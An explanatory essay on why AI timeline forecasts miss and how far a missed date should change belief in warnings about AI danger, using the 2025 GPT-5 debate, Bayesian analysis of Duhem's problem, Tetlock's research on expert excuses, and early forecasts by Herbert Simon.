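# Why AI timelines miss, and what a miss says about AI danger

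## What an AI timeline assumes, and what a claim of danger assumes

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that can do whatever people can do. Careful forecasters spread probabilities over a range of years instead of giving a single date. Many people who publish timelines also warn that advanced AI could do great harm, including causing human extinction. Forecasters have been getting the dates wrong since the 1950s, some by expecting too much and others too little. When a predicted year passes without the predicted AI, critics tend to say that the warnings deserve less belief as well. They are sometimes right, depending on which assumption behind the date failed and whether the warning also needed it.

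### The dispute over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Expectations were very high, largely because of OpenAI itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using the model to having an adviser with a doctorate in any subject. The launch had technical faults, OpenAI shut off its older models without warning and then reversed the decision, and many users saw little improvement. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* recounts that New Scientist read the modest gains as a sign of slowing progress, and that the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

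Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) Sacks wrote that those narratives depended on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models scored about the same on tests, their makers kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Cowen was pleased with GPT-5, but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian.

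Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, published an essay in the New York Times under a headline about the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence. Yet when pressed, Marcus gave eight to fifteen years as a reasonable range for AGI, which is soon enough that it still deserves thought.

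GPT-5 may not even have fallen short of the trend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of programming task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Obsolete gives METR's figures as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. Allowing for the gaps between releases (34 months, then 29), the horizon doubled roughly every seven months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every six between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who publishes his own timelines, reviewed the same evidence in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Very fast progress might have brought horizons of eight hours by that August, but this hadn't happened. Progress was still somewhat quicker than the historical rate, with a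 doubling about every 135 days in 2025 against 185 in 2024. Those numbers make the fastest scenarios somewhat less likely without making the ordinary trend any less likely.

In December 2025 MIT Technology Review published interviews with prominent people in AI safety about whether the episode had changed their minds. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* includes the article's introduction, which draws on conversations with 20 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science. The group as a whole still held that AGI was possible and very dangerous. Hinton said the biggest change of recent years was that people who are hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, now call the technology dangerous. Most of the interviewees had lengthened their timelines slightly over the year, and some were glad. "Thank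 God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

Two of the replies addressed whether concern about AI depends on a short timeline. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that experts had long expected AGI to be many decades away, and that most now expected it in anywhere from a few years to 20. Even a 30-year wait, she said, would justify putting a lot of people to work on the problem. Russell's reply may well hold for his own argument, but it does not cover everyone who gives such warnings. Kokotajlo's scenario has a year in its title, though he and his co-authors have since moved their dates later, and then earlier again.

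In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) answered the critics by comparing them to an imagined listener who hears a warning in 1906 of a growing risk of war between the great powers, and announces in 1911 that five peaceful years have disproved it. In his second example, a listener dismisses a November 2019 warning about Covid the following February. The comparison shows that a quiet stretch early in the period of risk cannot refute a warning about the whole period. But Mowshowitz picked two warnings that came true, and he could as easily have picked warnings that never did. How much the quiet years should count against a warning depends on how likely the warner had said the event was in those years, and this can be calculated.

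The argument may have influenced policy in Washington. Shortly after Sacks's post, President Trump allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. A think-tank researcher told the Financial Times that the administration's drive to spread American AI abroad probably reflected a changed view of how likely a sudden take-off was. Mowshowitz disputed the order of events in a post the same month, *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, arguing that officials had chosen their policy months earlier and then used GPT-5 as a talking point.

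80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that forecasters' timelines lengthened in late 2025 and then shortened sharply early in 2026. By October Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress. The heads of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic. In November Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on the news site Defense One, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive within the next year. Krishnan's verdict of "proven wrong" looked premature fifteen months after he gave it. None of this settles whether the warnings of danger are true.

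### What goes into a date

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be doing the whole job of a software engineer in most large firms by 2032. That date rests on at least six assumptions: developers will keep getting more computing power, their methods will keep improving, the forecaster has correctly judged how capable a system must be to do the job, the present paradigm (the general approach to building AI) can produce such a system, firms will adopt it promptly, and no government or developer will call a halt. The forecaster's degree of confidence can also be wrong, even when the assumptions are reasonable. An error source is a false assumption or a wrong degree of confidence that explains a miss.

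| Error source | How the 2032 forecast could miss |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Investors stop paying for larger training runs in 2028. |
| Algorithmic progress | Researchers find better methods at half the expected rate, or at twice it. |
| Ability needed for the milestone | The system passes every coding test but cannot work out what a client wants. |
| Paradigm | Language models of any size prove unable to learn on the job. |
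| Adoption (deployment friction) | The system exists in 2031, and firms take until 2037 to reorganise around it. |
| Deliberate delay | Governments halt large training runs for two years. |
| Overconfidence | The forecaster gave 90% to a date for which the evidence supported 50%. |

Forecasters often combine computing power and algorithmic progress into one quantity, called effective compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which produce a more capable system with the same computing power. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the computing power, the efficiency gain is three. Effective compute is that gain multiplied by the computing power used in training, as explained in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since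 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, collects three estimates that put the yearly efficiency gain from better methods at about three- to fourfold, and questions what they measure.

With these numbers one can see how each error moves a date. Let c be the yearly growth in computing power, a the yearly gain from methods, and R the factor by which the milestone's requirement exceeds today's effective compute. The waiting time in years is then

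T = log R / log(c × a).

If c = 5, a = 3 and, for illustration, R is one million, the wait is 5.1 years. Raising a from three to four shortens it to 4.6 years, while halving c lengthens it to 6.9. If the milestone needs a thousand times more than the forecaster supposed, the wait is still only 7.7 years, because growth is exponential. But R is also the number with the least evidence behind it, because nobody can measure what a milestone requires before somebody reaches it. And if the paradigm cannot reach the milestone at all, R has no finite value and the formula gives no date.

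The growth in computing power is less secure than a smooth trend suggests. By Epoch AI's figures, training costs for the largest models are rising 3.5-fold a year, so the growth can continue only if funding keeps rising too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computation used in single training runs can grow faster than that, at fivefold a year, for a while if developers give each run a larger share of their chips or let it run longer, but not indefinitely.

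Forecasts can also underestimate how quickly methods improve. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from roughly five hours for the version released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative. Computing power that grows fivefold a year grows only about 1.4-fold in two and a half months, so better methods probably produced most of the gain. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

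Forecasters can easily misjudge the ability needed for a milestone because tests are narrower than jobs. METR found in 2025 that AI-written code that passed automated tests often still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it. A forecaster who assumed that passing the tests was enough would have predicted too early a date for AI to do the job.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different kind of objection, to the paradigm itself. It lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, reliability and three other problems, and argues that language models have made no progress on any of them. If that were so, more computing power would not bring AGI nearer. But this claim is hard to reconcile with models that now finish half of the software tasks that take a person a working day or more, since such tasks require planning. The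 weaker claim that some necessary ability is still missing is harder to rule out.

Adoption matters only for forecasts about AI's effects, but people often confuse it with ability. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September Mowshowitz estimated that the true share was closer to 40%, and 20–25% for code that went into production. He thought Amodei had misjudged the speed of adoption more than the models' abilities. Forecasts can also miss because of deliberate delay. In 2023 an open letter called on developers to pause frontier research for six months. If they had agreed, many forecasts would have run late for a reason unrelated to how hard AI is to build.

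### What goes into a warning

One can take warnings apart in the same way. Six claims of danger come up again and again, and few people hold all of them with equal force:

- AI will come to exceed people in the abilities that let people control what happens to them.
- Alignment is hard: developers will struggle to make very capable systems pursue what their makers and users intend.
- Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, will be fast, or will leave one developer far ahead of everyone else.
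- Competition will push developers to take risks that each of them would rather avoid.
- People will misuse AI, for instance to attack computer systems or to make biological weapons.
- There is little time to prepare.

Only the claim about time to prepare contains a date. The takeoff claim contains a duration, measured from whenever AI reaches human level, whether that is 2028 or 2060. Alignment could be just as hard in either year. The claim about preparation compares the time until dangerous systems arrive with the time needed to get ready for them, so a longer wait helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. Small changes in a forecast also affect this claim less than one might expect. Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes on this, sees no big practical difference between a median of six years and one of fifteen. A rise from 20% to 50% in the chance that AI will fully automate AI research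 within three years would matter much more.

Sacks's post of August 2025 disputed both that takeoff would be fast and that it would produce a single runaway leader. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also read the post as saying that the fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. Close competition in 2025 is weak evidence about the speed of a takeoff that had not started. People who expect a fast takeoff mostly expect it to begin once AI can do AI research, and nothing in their view stops companies from leapfrogging each other before then. Close competition is better evidence against a single runaway leader, since a race that is close at the start of a takeoff is more likely to produce several leaders. But as Obsolete points out, a developer that automated its own research would have strong reasons to keep quiet about it, and the models on public sale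 would not show the gap. Sacks allowed that the race was "highly dynamic" and that the picture could change.

On whether AI will exceed people, Sacks observed in the post that models cannot set their own goals and need constant checking, which Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, counted among his main reasons for optimism. But he was describing the models of 2025, and the claim that AI will exceed people concerns later ones. Sacks did not address whether alignment is hard. On misuse he came close to agreeing with the people he was attacking, because he named a marriage of corporate and state power as the most likely AI dystopia. In June 2026, after leaving his White House post, he still saw "very little evidence" of a coming catastrophe, but he described Anthropic's model Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI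 czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, Mowshowitz's summary of an earlier episode of the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, reports that the hosts also agreed that the risk to human existence was real but had not arrived yet, though the transcript does not show which of them said so.

Sacks's evidence about competition arguably helps the other side. He saw the close race among five companies as good news, but it is a problem for anyone who fears that rivalry will make developers cut corners. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of extinction from AI for many years, had published a commentary along these lines four months earlier. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) called it "very wrong" to picture one developer months ahead of the rest, and predicted fiercer competition than the scenario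 described. So a person can reject the idea of a lone leader and still worry about AI danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the industry understands the potential risks and is moving ahead anyway (PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026)). He is only one former insider, but his testimony bears on the claim that rivalry makes developers cut corners, which Sacks's August 2025 post had not refuted. Sacks's view had barely changed. He told CBS News that month, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)).

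### From a missed date to a claim of danger

Anyone drawing a lesson from a miss should first check whether the forecaster predicted a date, and with what probability. The miss can then be relevant to AI danger in two ways.

A missed forecast can weaken a claim of danger if both rest on the same assumption. A fast takeoff requires AI systems to find better methods quickly, so if a forecast fails because such methods are much harder to find than expected, a fast takeoff should also seem less likely. If the forecast fails because hospitals and banks are slow to buy software, alignment is no easier than before, but warnings of sudden mass unemployment do look weaker. If it fails because something quite different replaces language models, much of the evidence on how AI systems misbehave may not carry over, and the new systems could be more or less dangerous than it suggests. Deliberate delay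 can also matter. If rival developers agreed to stop for a year and kept to it, the date would slip, and any danger claim that assumes competition always drives developers forward would be weaker.

A missed date can also weaken a warning about danger by casting doubt on the forecaster. Someone who was confidently wrong about a date may be a poor judge of AI in general. A reader who believed the warning because they trusted the forecaster's intuition about where the technology was going should now believe it much less, because the date came from the same intuition. The miss matters little if the reader's belief rested on an argument they can examine or on experiments that others can repeat.

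Forecasters lose credibility for predicting progress that is too slow as well as too fast. Someone surprised by how fast AI progressed in 2026 has shown poor judgement about AI, which is a reason to trust that person's warnings less. But the same miss means that less time remains than the forecaster thought, which strengthens the claim about preparation. Critics' records count too, so anyone who discounts a warning because its author once named the wrong year should equally discount an official who announced in August 2025 that events had refuted the idea of AGI arriving soon.

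## How to divide the blame for a missed date

When a predicted year passes without the predicted AI, something in the forecast was wrong, but the miss alone does not show what. Long before anyone forecast AI, the French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He argued that physicists never derive a prediction from a single hypothesis. They derive it from the hypothesis under test together with many others, including the theories behind their measuring instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but the experiment does not show which.

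Duhem gives the example of Newton's theory that light consists of tiny, very fast projectiles. Combined with assumptions about how water and air attract and repel the projectiles, the theory implies that light travels faster in water than in air. In the nineteenth century, Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, seems to have thought that such a result would permanently rule out the projectile theory. Duhem argued that Foucault had refuted the theory and the assumptions only as a group, so physicists who cared enough could have kept the projectiles and changed the assumptions about forces. A physicist who blames one hypothesis is relying on all the others, and needs good reason to trust them.

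A critic who concludes from a missed AI forecast that AI will never speed up its own development assumes that investment, adoption and everything else went as forecast, while a forecaster who blames slow adoption assumes that the research did.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece. Analysts can check only some parts of an AI forecast separately. They can count the chips sold each quarter whether or not AGI has arrived, but they can't check the ability that a milestone requires on its own.

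### Sharing the blame by probability

Probability theory shows how far a miss should lower belief in each assumption before anyone has investigated the cause. Let h be the probability of the assumption of interest, for instance that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Let a be the probability that everything else the date needs will hold. Suppose the two are independent, and the predicted AI arrives on time if both hold and not otherwise. A miss then rules out the one case in which both hold, which had probability ha. That leaves 1 − ha, and the assumption of interest is true in h(1 − a) of it. So after the miss

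new h = h(1 − a) / (1 − ha).

The philosopher Michael Strevens analysed this kind of case in 2001, in one of several Bayesian treatments of the problem that Gershman (2019) lists. Bayesian treatments represent degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability. The more certain the rest of the forecast was, the more of the blame falls on the assumption of interest. If h, the probability of that assumption, starts at 0.6 and a, the probability of the rest, is 0.3, the miss lowers h to 0.51. If a is 0.9, h falls to 0.13.

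The formula also shows how much five peaceful years should count against a warning of war, a question left over from Mowshowitz's comparison with 1906. Let h be the chance that the warning is sound, and let a be the chance that war comes within five years if the warning is sound. Assume that there will be no war if the warning is unsound. A listener who starts with h at 0.5 should lower it only to 0.47 by 1911 if the warner had put a at 10%, but to 0.17 if the warner had put a at 80%. So the listener in Mowshowitz's story is foolish only if the warner hadn't expected war so soon.

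*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) shows that this simple formula leaves out something important, using a case from astronomy that Jon Dorling first analysed in 1979. Over long periods the moon appeared to be speeding up in its orbit. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers took it as a triumph for the theory. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, so the same observations contradicted Newton. Almost all astronomers kept Newton's theory and instead gave up a hidden assumption, that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to affect the observations.

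Dorling argued that this apparent favouritism was rational. He guessed that a scientist of the time might plausibly have given the theory a probability of 0.9 and the hidden assumption 0.6. Adams's correction lowers these to 0.897 and 0.003. From the same starting values, the simple formula would have lowered the theory to 0.78. The difference comes from the rival theories. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the belief a scientist gave to Newton's rivals went to theories that would by themselves make the moon speed up in this way. Giving up Newton's theory would therefore hardly have helped to explain the observations, whereas giving up the hidden assumption explained them at once.

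How the blame divides depends most on how well the alternatives to each assumption predict what happened, and less on the starting probabilities. Dorling also tried starting probabilities of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the hidden assumption, for which the simple formula gives the theory 0.13. The theory fell only to 0.56, while the hidden assumption fell to 0.07 even though it started out much more probable.

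Dorling contrasted this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as nearly every rival theory had predicted, so Marx's followers could not blame a side assumption and leave the theory almost as credible as before. Most missed AI dates are more like the Marx case than the moon case. If AGI doesn't come by 2030, people who doubted that it would come by then will have predicted the miss. More detailed facts can change this. Suppose that by 2030 an AI system is cheap and passes every test of a hospital job, but hospitals still haven't bought it. Sceptics who said that AI could not do the work didn't predict that outcome, so less of the blame falls on the forecaster's view of what AI can do.

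The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects that the calculation doesn't settle which hypothesis deserves the blame. It shows what a person with certain starting beliefs should conclude, and someone with other starting beliefs will conclude something else. According to Hartmann (2024), Mayo called the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem". She also points out that scientists often do find the faulty hypothesis, by collecting evidence about each one separately. Her objection is fair, but the probabilities are still worth having for AI forecasts because they show how much such evidence would matter.

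### A forecast with three assumptions

Suppose that somebody forecasts that AI will be doing most office work by 2031. The date needs three things:

- S: AI greatly speeds up AI research (probability 0.5).
- C: computing power grows as expected (0.8).
- F: firms adopt the systems fast (0.5).

If S, C and F are independent, the forecast has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe from AI at any time, not just by 2031, is 0.3 if S holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. S is then a shared assumption because it affects both the date and the danger, while C and F affect only the date. The chance of a catastrophe at any time, as estimated before 2031, is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. All these numbers are invented, and only how they change matters.

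Suppose 2031 passes, people still do most office work, and nobody has looked into why. C and F together had a probability of 0.4, so the probability of S falls to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375. The chance of catastrophe falls to 0.375 × 0.3 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.175.

| What happens | Chance of S | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 has not come yet | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The date passes and the cause is unknown | 0.375 | 0.175 |
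| The date passes and adoption was slow | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The date passes although adoption was fast | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| The date passes and S was false | 0 | 0.10 |
| The forecast comes true | 1 | 0.30 |

Slow adoption is enough to explain the miss, so S returns to 0.50 and the chance of catastrophe to 0.20. Neither rises higher, because slow adoption would have caused the miss whether or not AI was speeding up research. Finding one faulty assumption does not confirm the others, though forecasters sometimes talk as if it does. If investigators instead establish that adoption was fast, only S and C are left to blame. S then falls below its value with no finding at all, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 0.13.

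The 0.175 for an unexplained miss is an average over what an investigation might find. After the miss, there is a 62.5% chance that adoption was slow, which would raise the figure to 0.20, and a 37.5% chance that it was fast, which would lower it to 0.13. An honest investigator must therefore be prepared to find either. Someone who would have reported slow adoption regardless of the facts has learned nothing and should stay at 0.175.

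A critic who lowers their estimate to 0.10 solely because the date was missed has also concluded that S was false, and needs evidence for that. Anyone who would lower their estimate after a miss should also be willing to raise it to 0.30 if AI takes over most office work by 2031.

An unexplained miss changes so little partly because a 20% forecast usually doesn't come true. It changes a more confident forecaster's estimates more. If S, C and F each have a probability of 0.9, the forecast date has a probability of 0.73 and the chance of catastrophe starts at 0.28. An unexplained miss lowers the probability of S to 0.63 and the chance of catastrophe to 0.23, twice the drop in the first case.

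The example makes two questionable independence assumptions. One is that S, C and F do not affect each other, but firms are probably keen to buy an AI that speeds up research. Suppose fast adoption has a probability of 0.7 if S holds and 0.3 if it doesn't, which still averages 0.5. Slow adoption is then evidence against S. Finding it lowers the probability of S to 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe to 0.16, almost exactly what it would be after an unexplained miss under the same assumptions.

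The other assumption is that the speed of adoption doesn't itself affect the danger. But slow adoption could reduce the danger by giving governments time to act and leaving AI systems in control of less. Suppose the chance of catastrophe when S holds is 0.4 with fast adoption and 0.2 with slow. If S, C and F are again independent, the starting figure is still 0.20, but learning that adoption was slow now lowers it to 0.15, even though it doesn't change the probability of S.

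S is also ambiguous, because "AI greatly speeds up AI research" might mean by 2031 or ever. If investigators find only that it hadn't happened by 2031, it may still happen in 2036, and the chance of catastrophe should stay somewhere above 0.10. Critics who say that events have refuted a fast takeoff often overlook this.

### What a miss shows about the forecaster

Many readers take their estimate of AI danger from a forecaster they trust. The same arithmetic shows how much a miss should lower that trust.

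Suppose a reader thinks it 70% likely that a forecaster is careful and 30% likely that the forecaster is overconfident. Events to which a careful forecaster gives 80% happen 80% of the time. For an overconfident one they happen half the time. If the forecaster gave a date 80% and it passed, the miss had a chance of 0.2 from a careful forecaster and 0.5 from an overconfident one. The probability that the forecaster is careful then falls to

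0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.48.

If the forecaster had given the date only a 20% chance, a miss was likely whether the forecaster was careful (probability 0.8) or overconfident (say, 0.9). The miss then lowers the probability that the forecaster is careful only from 0.70 to 0.67. Quoting a forecaster's date without its probability therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a miss.

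How much a miss changes a reader's belief in the danger depends on how much the reader had relied on the forecaster. For example, a reader might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20 if the forecaster is careful and 0.05 if not, and, being unsure which is true, start at 0.155. A miss lowers this to 0.12 if the forecaster had given the date an 80% chance, but only to 0.15 if the forecaster had given it a 20% chance.

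Knowing why the date failed does not cancel this second effect. A date cannot be more probable than any assumption it depends on, so a forecaster who gave 80% to the date must have given at least 80% to fast adoption. If adoption turns out slow, S may be untouched, but the forecaster was still very sure of something false. The diagnosis can limit the damage somewhat, because a person who misjudges how hospitals buy software may be an excellent judge of neural networks, and readers could reasonably keep trusting them on that subject. Readers should trust the forecaster less if the overconfidence is a habit. A second miss on an unrelated 80% date would lower the probability of "careful" from 0.48 to 0.27.

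Whether people who are wrong about dates are also worse judges of danger is an empirical matter, on which forecasting tournaments offer some evidence.

### When a diagnosis is an excuse

All this gives forecasters a strong motive to blame a missed date on an assumption that the danger claim doesn't need. Blaming slow adoption restores the estimate to 0.20, while blaming unexpectedly hard research lowers it to 0.10. Blaming adoption is also less embarrassing for someone whose reputation depends on understanding the research. If forecasters can always find an assumption to blame that leaves the danger claim intact, treating the date and the danger as separate claims just protects the danger claim from losing support.

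There is good evidence that experts behave this way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics and then asked many of them to explain their failures. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* catalogues the defences they gave. Big Think quotes a summary by the critic Louis Menand, who wrote in the New Yorker that experts "insist that they were just off on timing" or offer some other reason why they were not really wrong. The main defences have obvious counterparts in forecasting AI:

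- The forecaster was just off on timing. AGI is coming, only later.
- The forecaster was almost right. A company was months away when its funding fell through.
- Something improbable got in the way, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips.
- The forecaster was wrong for the right reasons. It was better to expect AGI too early than too late.
- The forecast never got a fair trial. It assumed that governments would not interfere, and they did.

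Tetlock didn't dismiss these defences, since any of them may be true. In 1988 some experts expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian over the next five years. They later defended the forecast by arguing that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded, which is at least a serious argument. The defences are suspicious because the experts who had been most confident used them most often, and those who relied on them heavily tended not to change their beliefs afterwards.

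Tetlock measured this. Experts had said in advance how likely each outcome was, on their own view and on a rival view, so he could use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far each of them ought to shift their beliefs. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. After surprises, the foxes shifted about 59% of the prescribed distance and the hedgehogs 19%, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that hedgehogs even shifted in the wrong direction in some exercises, and that few experts, unless prompted, considered how likely an event would be if their own view were wrong. That probability largely determined the result in Dorling's moon example, and an expert who leaves it out will nearly always lower their confidence in a favourite theory too little.

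The defence that a forecast was "just off on timing" deserves the most suspicion in AI, because most claims of danger have no date and the defence can be reused indefinitely. But if the forecaster was confident each time, each miss should still lower belief in the underlying claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is possible with present methods, and the forecaster says that if it is, it has an 80% chance of arriving within five years. If five years pass without AGI, the reader's 50% should fall to 17%. If the forecaster then says the same about the next five years and they also pass without AGI, it should fall to 4%. A forecaster who had spread the probability over 40 years would have given the reader much less reason to doubt the claim, but would also have told people less about when to prepare.

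The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, described how a whole scientific community can do what Tetlock's experts did individually. In his example, a physicist finds that a planet has strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicts. The physicist keeps the theory and proposes that an unknown planet is pulling on the first. When telescopes don't find the unknown planet, the physicist supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the physicist blames a magnetic field. Lakatos called Newton's theory the "hard core" of a research programme, which scientists protect by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it.

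Lakatos thought this was sometimes acceptable. A programme is "progressive" if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and "degenerating" if they only explain away failures after the fact. Astronomy has an example of each. In the 1840s, Uranus was off its predicted course. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and calculated where an undiscovered planet would have to be to cause the deviation. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there in 1846 and found Neptune. Gershman uses this case to show that a hypothesis added to save a theory can lead to a discovery. Le Verrier later tried the same repair for Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it. Einstein showed in 1915 that the fault was in Newton's theory.

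The two repairs were equally respectable before anyone checked them with a telescope, so we can't recognise an excuse just from its form or the forecaster's motives. Lakatos's standard helps, but it is not strict enough alone. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, reports that Lakatos conceded that one can defend any hard core "progressively". With enough ingenuity, somebody can usually find a repair that makes some new prediction. A diagnosis of a missed AI date should therefore have to pass other tests as well.

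### Four tests of a diagnosis

Blaming a missed date on a failed assumption is more credible if the forecaster stated that assumption beforehand. In a long forecast with written assumptions, readers can see that the 2031 date depended on fast adoption and how likely the forecaster thought that was. Writing the assumptions down also stops the forecaster from adding a condition afterwards, such as the absence of regulation. A forecaster who gave only a year in an interview could later cite almost any assumption. Most public predictions about AI don't state their assumptions. A later explanation of the miss may still be correct, but the forecaster was free to choose it after seeing the result.

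Forecasters who blame a failed assumption also need a way to measure it separately from the miss. It is circular to argue that adoption must have been slow because AI isn't doing most office work. Surveys showing that firms had access to capable systems and didn't use them would be independent evidence. In the philosophy of science, *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly argues that auxiliary hypotheses can be more or less well tested, and that scientists can use this to decide what to give up. Computing power is the easiest error source to measure, and adoption is harder but manageable. There is almost no direct measure of the ability that a milestone requires, so forecasters who blame a miss on misjudging it are asking for more trust.

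Correcting the assumption should also make the forecast match what happened, because a real error can still be too small to explain the miss. In the effective-compute example, the wait is 5.1 years, so a forecaster at the start of 2026 would predict early 2031. If computing power then grows only half as fast as expected, the wait becomes 6.9 years and the corrected date is late 2032. If the milestone arrives around then, the shortfall in computing power explains the delay well. If it arrives only in early 2036, the shortfall accounts for less than two of the nearly five years of delay, and something else also went wrong. This check requires a forecast with explicit numbers, such as Cotra's 2020 forecast from computing power, which anybody can re-run with corrected numbers.

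The check is useful for successful forecasts too. If computing power grows half as fast as expected and methods improve twice as fast, the errors cancel and the date comes out right. The forecaster was lucky, and may be badly wrong about the next date.

Finally, a forecaster who corrects a missed forecast should make a new prediction with a date, because "it will happen eventually" can't be shown wrong. Le Verrier told astronomers where to point their telescopes, so they could check whether Neptune and Vulcan were there. A forecaster who blames slow adoption should be able to say, for instance, that half of large firms will be using such systems by 2034, and give a probability. If that prediction also fails, the reader can repeat the same arithmetic, and the forecaster will lose more credibility.

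These tests are useful even though they rarely give a conclusive answer. In the office-work example, the miss alone made slow adoption 62.5% likely. If separate measurements raise this to 90%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.13, or about 0.19. If the only further evidence is the forecaster's word, the chance of catastrophe should stay near 0.175. Critics who want to lower it to 0.10 likewise need measurements showing that AI failed to speed up research, and good reason to think it won't do so later.

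## Simon, Good and Moravec: early dates that passed

The oldest AI forecasts suit these tests well because the later history of computing shows what the forecasters were missing. Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each gave a date for machines that could match people. All three dates passed, and the three men were wrong about different things.

### Simon: chess in ten years, any work in twenty

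In November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, with whom he had built some of the first AI programs. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would write music that critics valued. They also claimed, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people do.

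Newell and Simon wrote symbolic programs, in which a person writes rules for manipulating symbols and adds heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try first. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that they admitted computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems. They expected heuristics to handle the rest. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the chess program behind the prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess".

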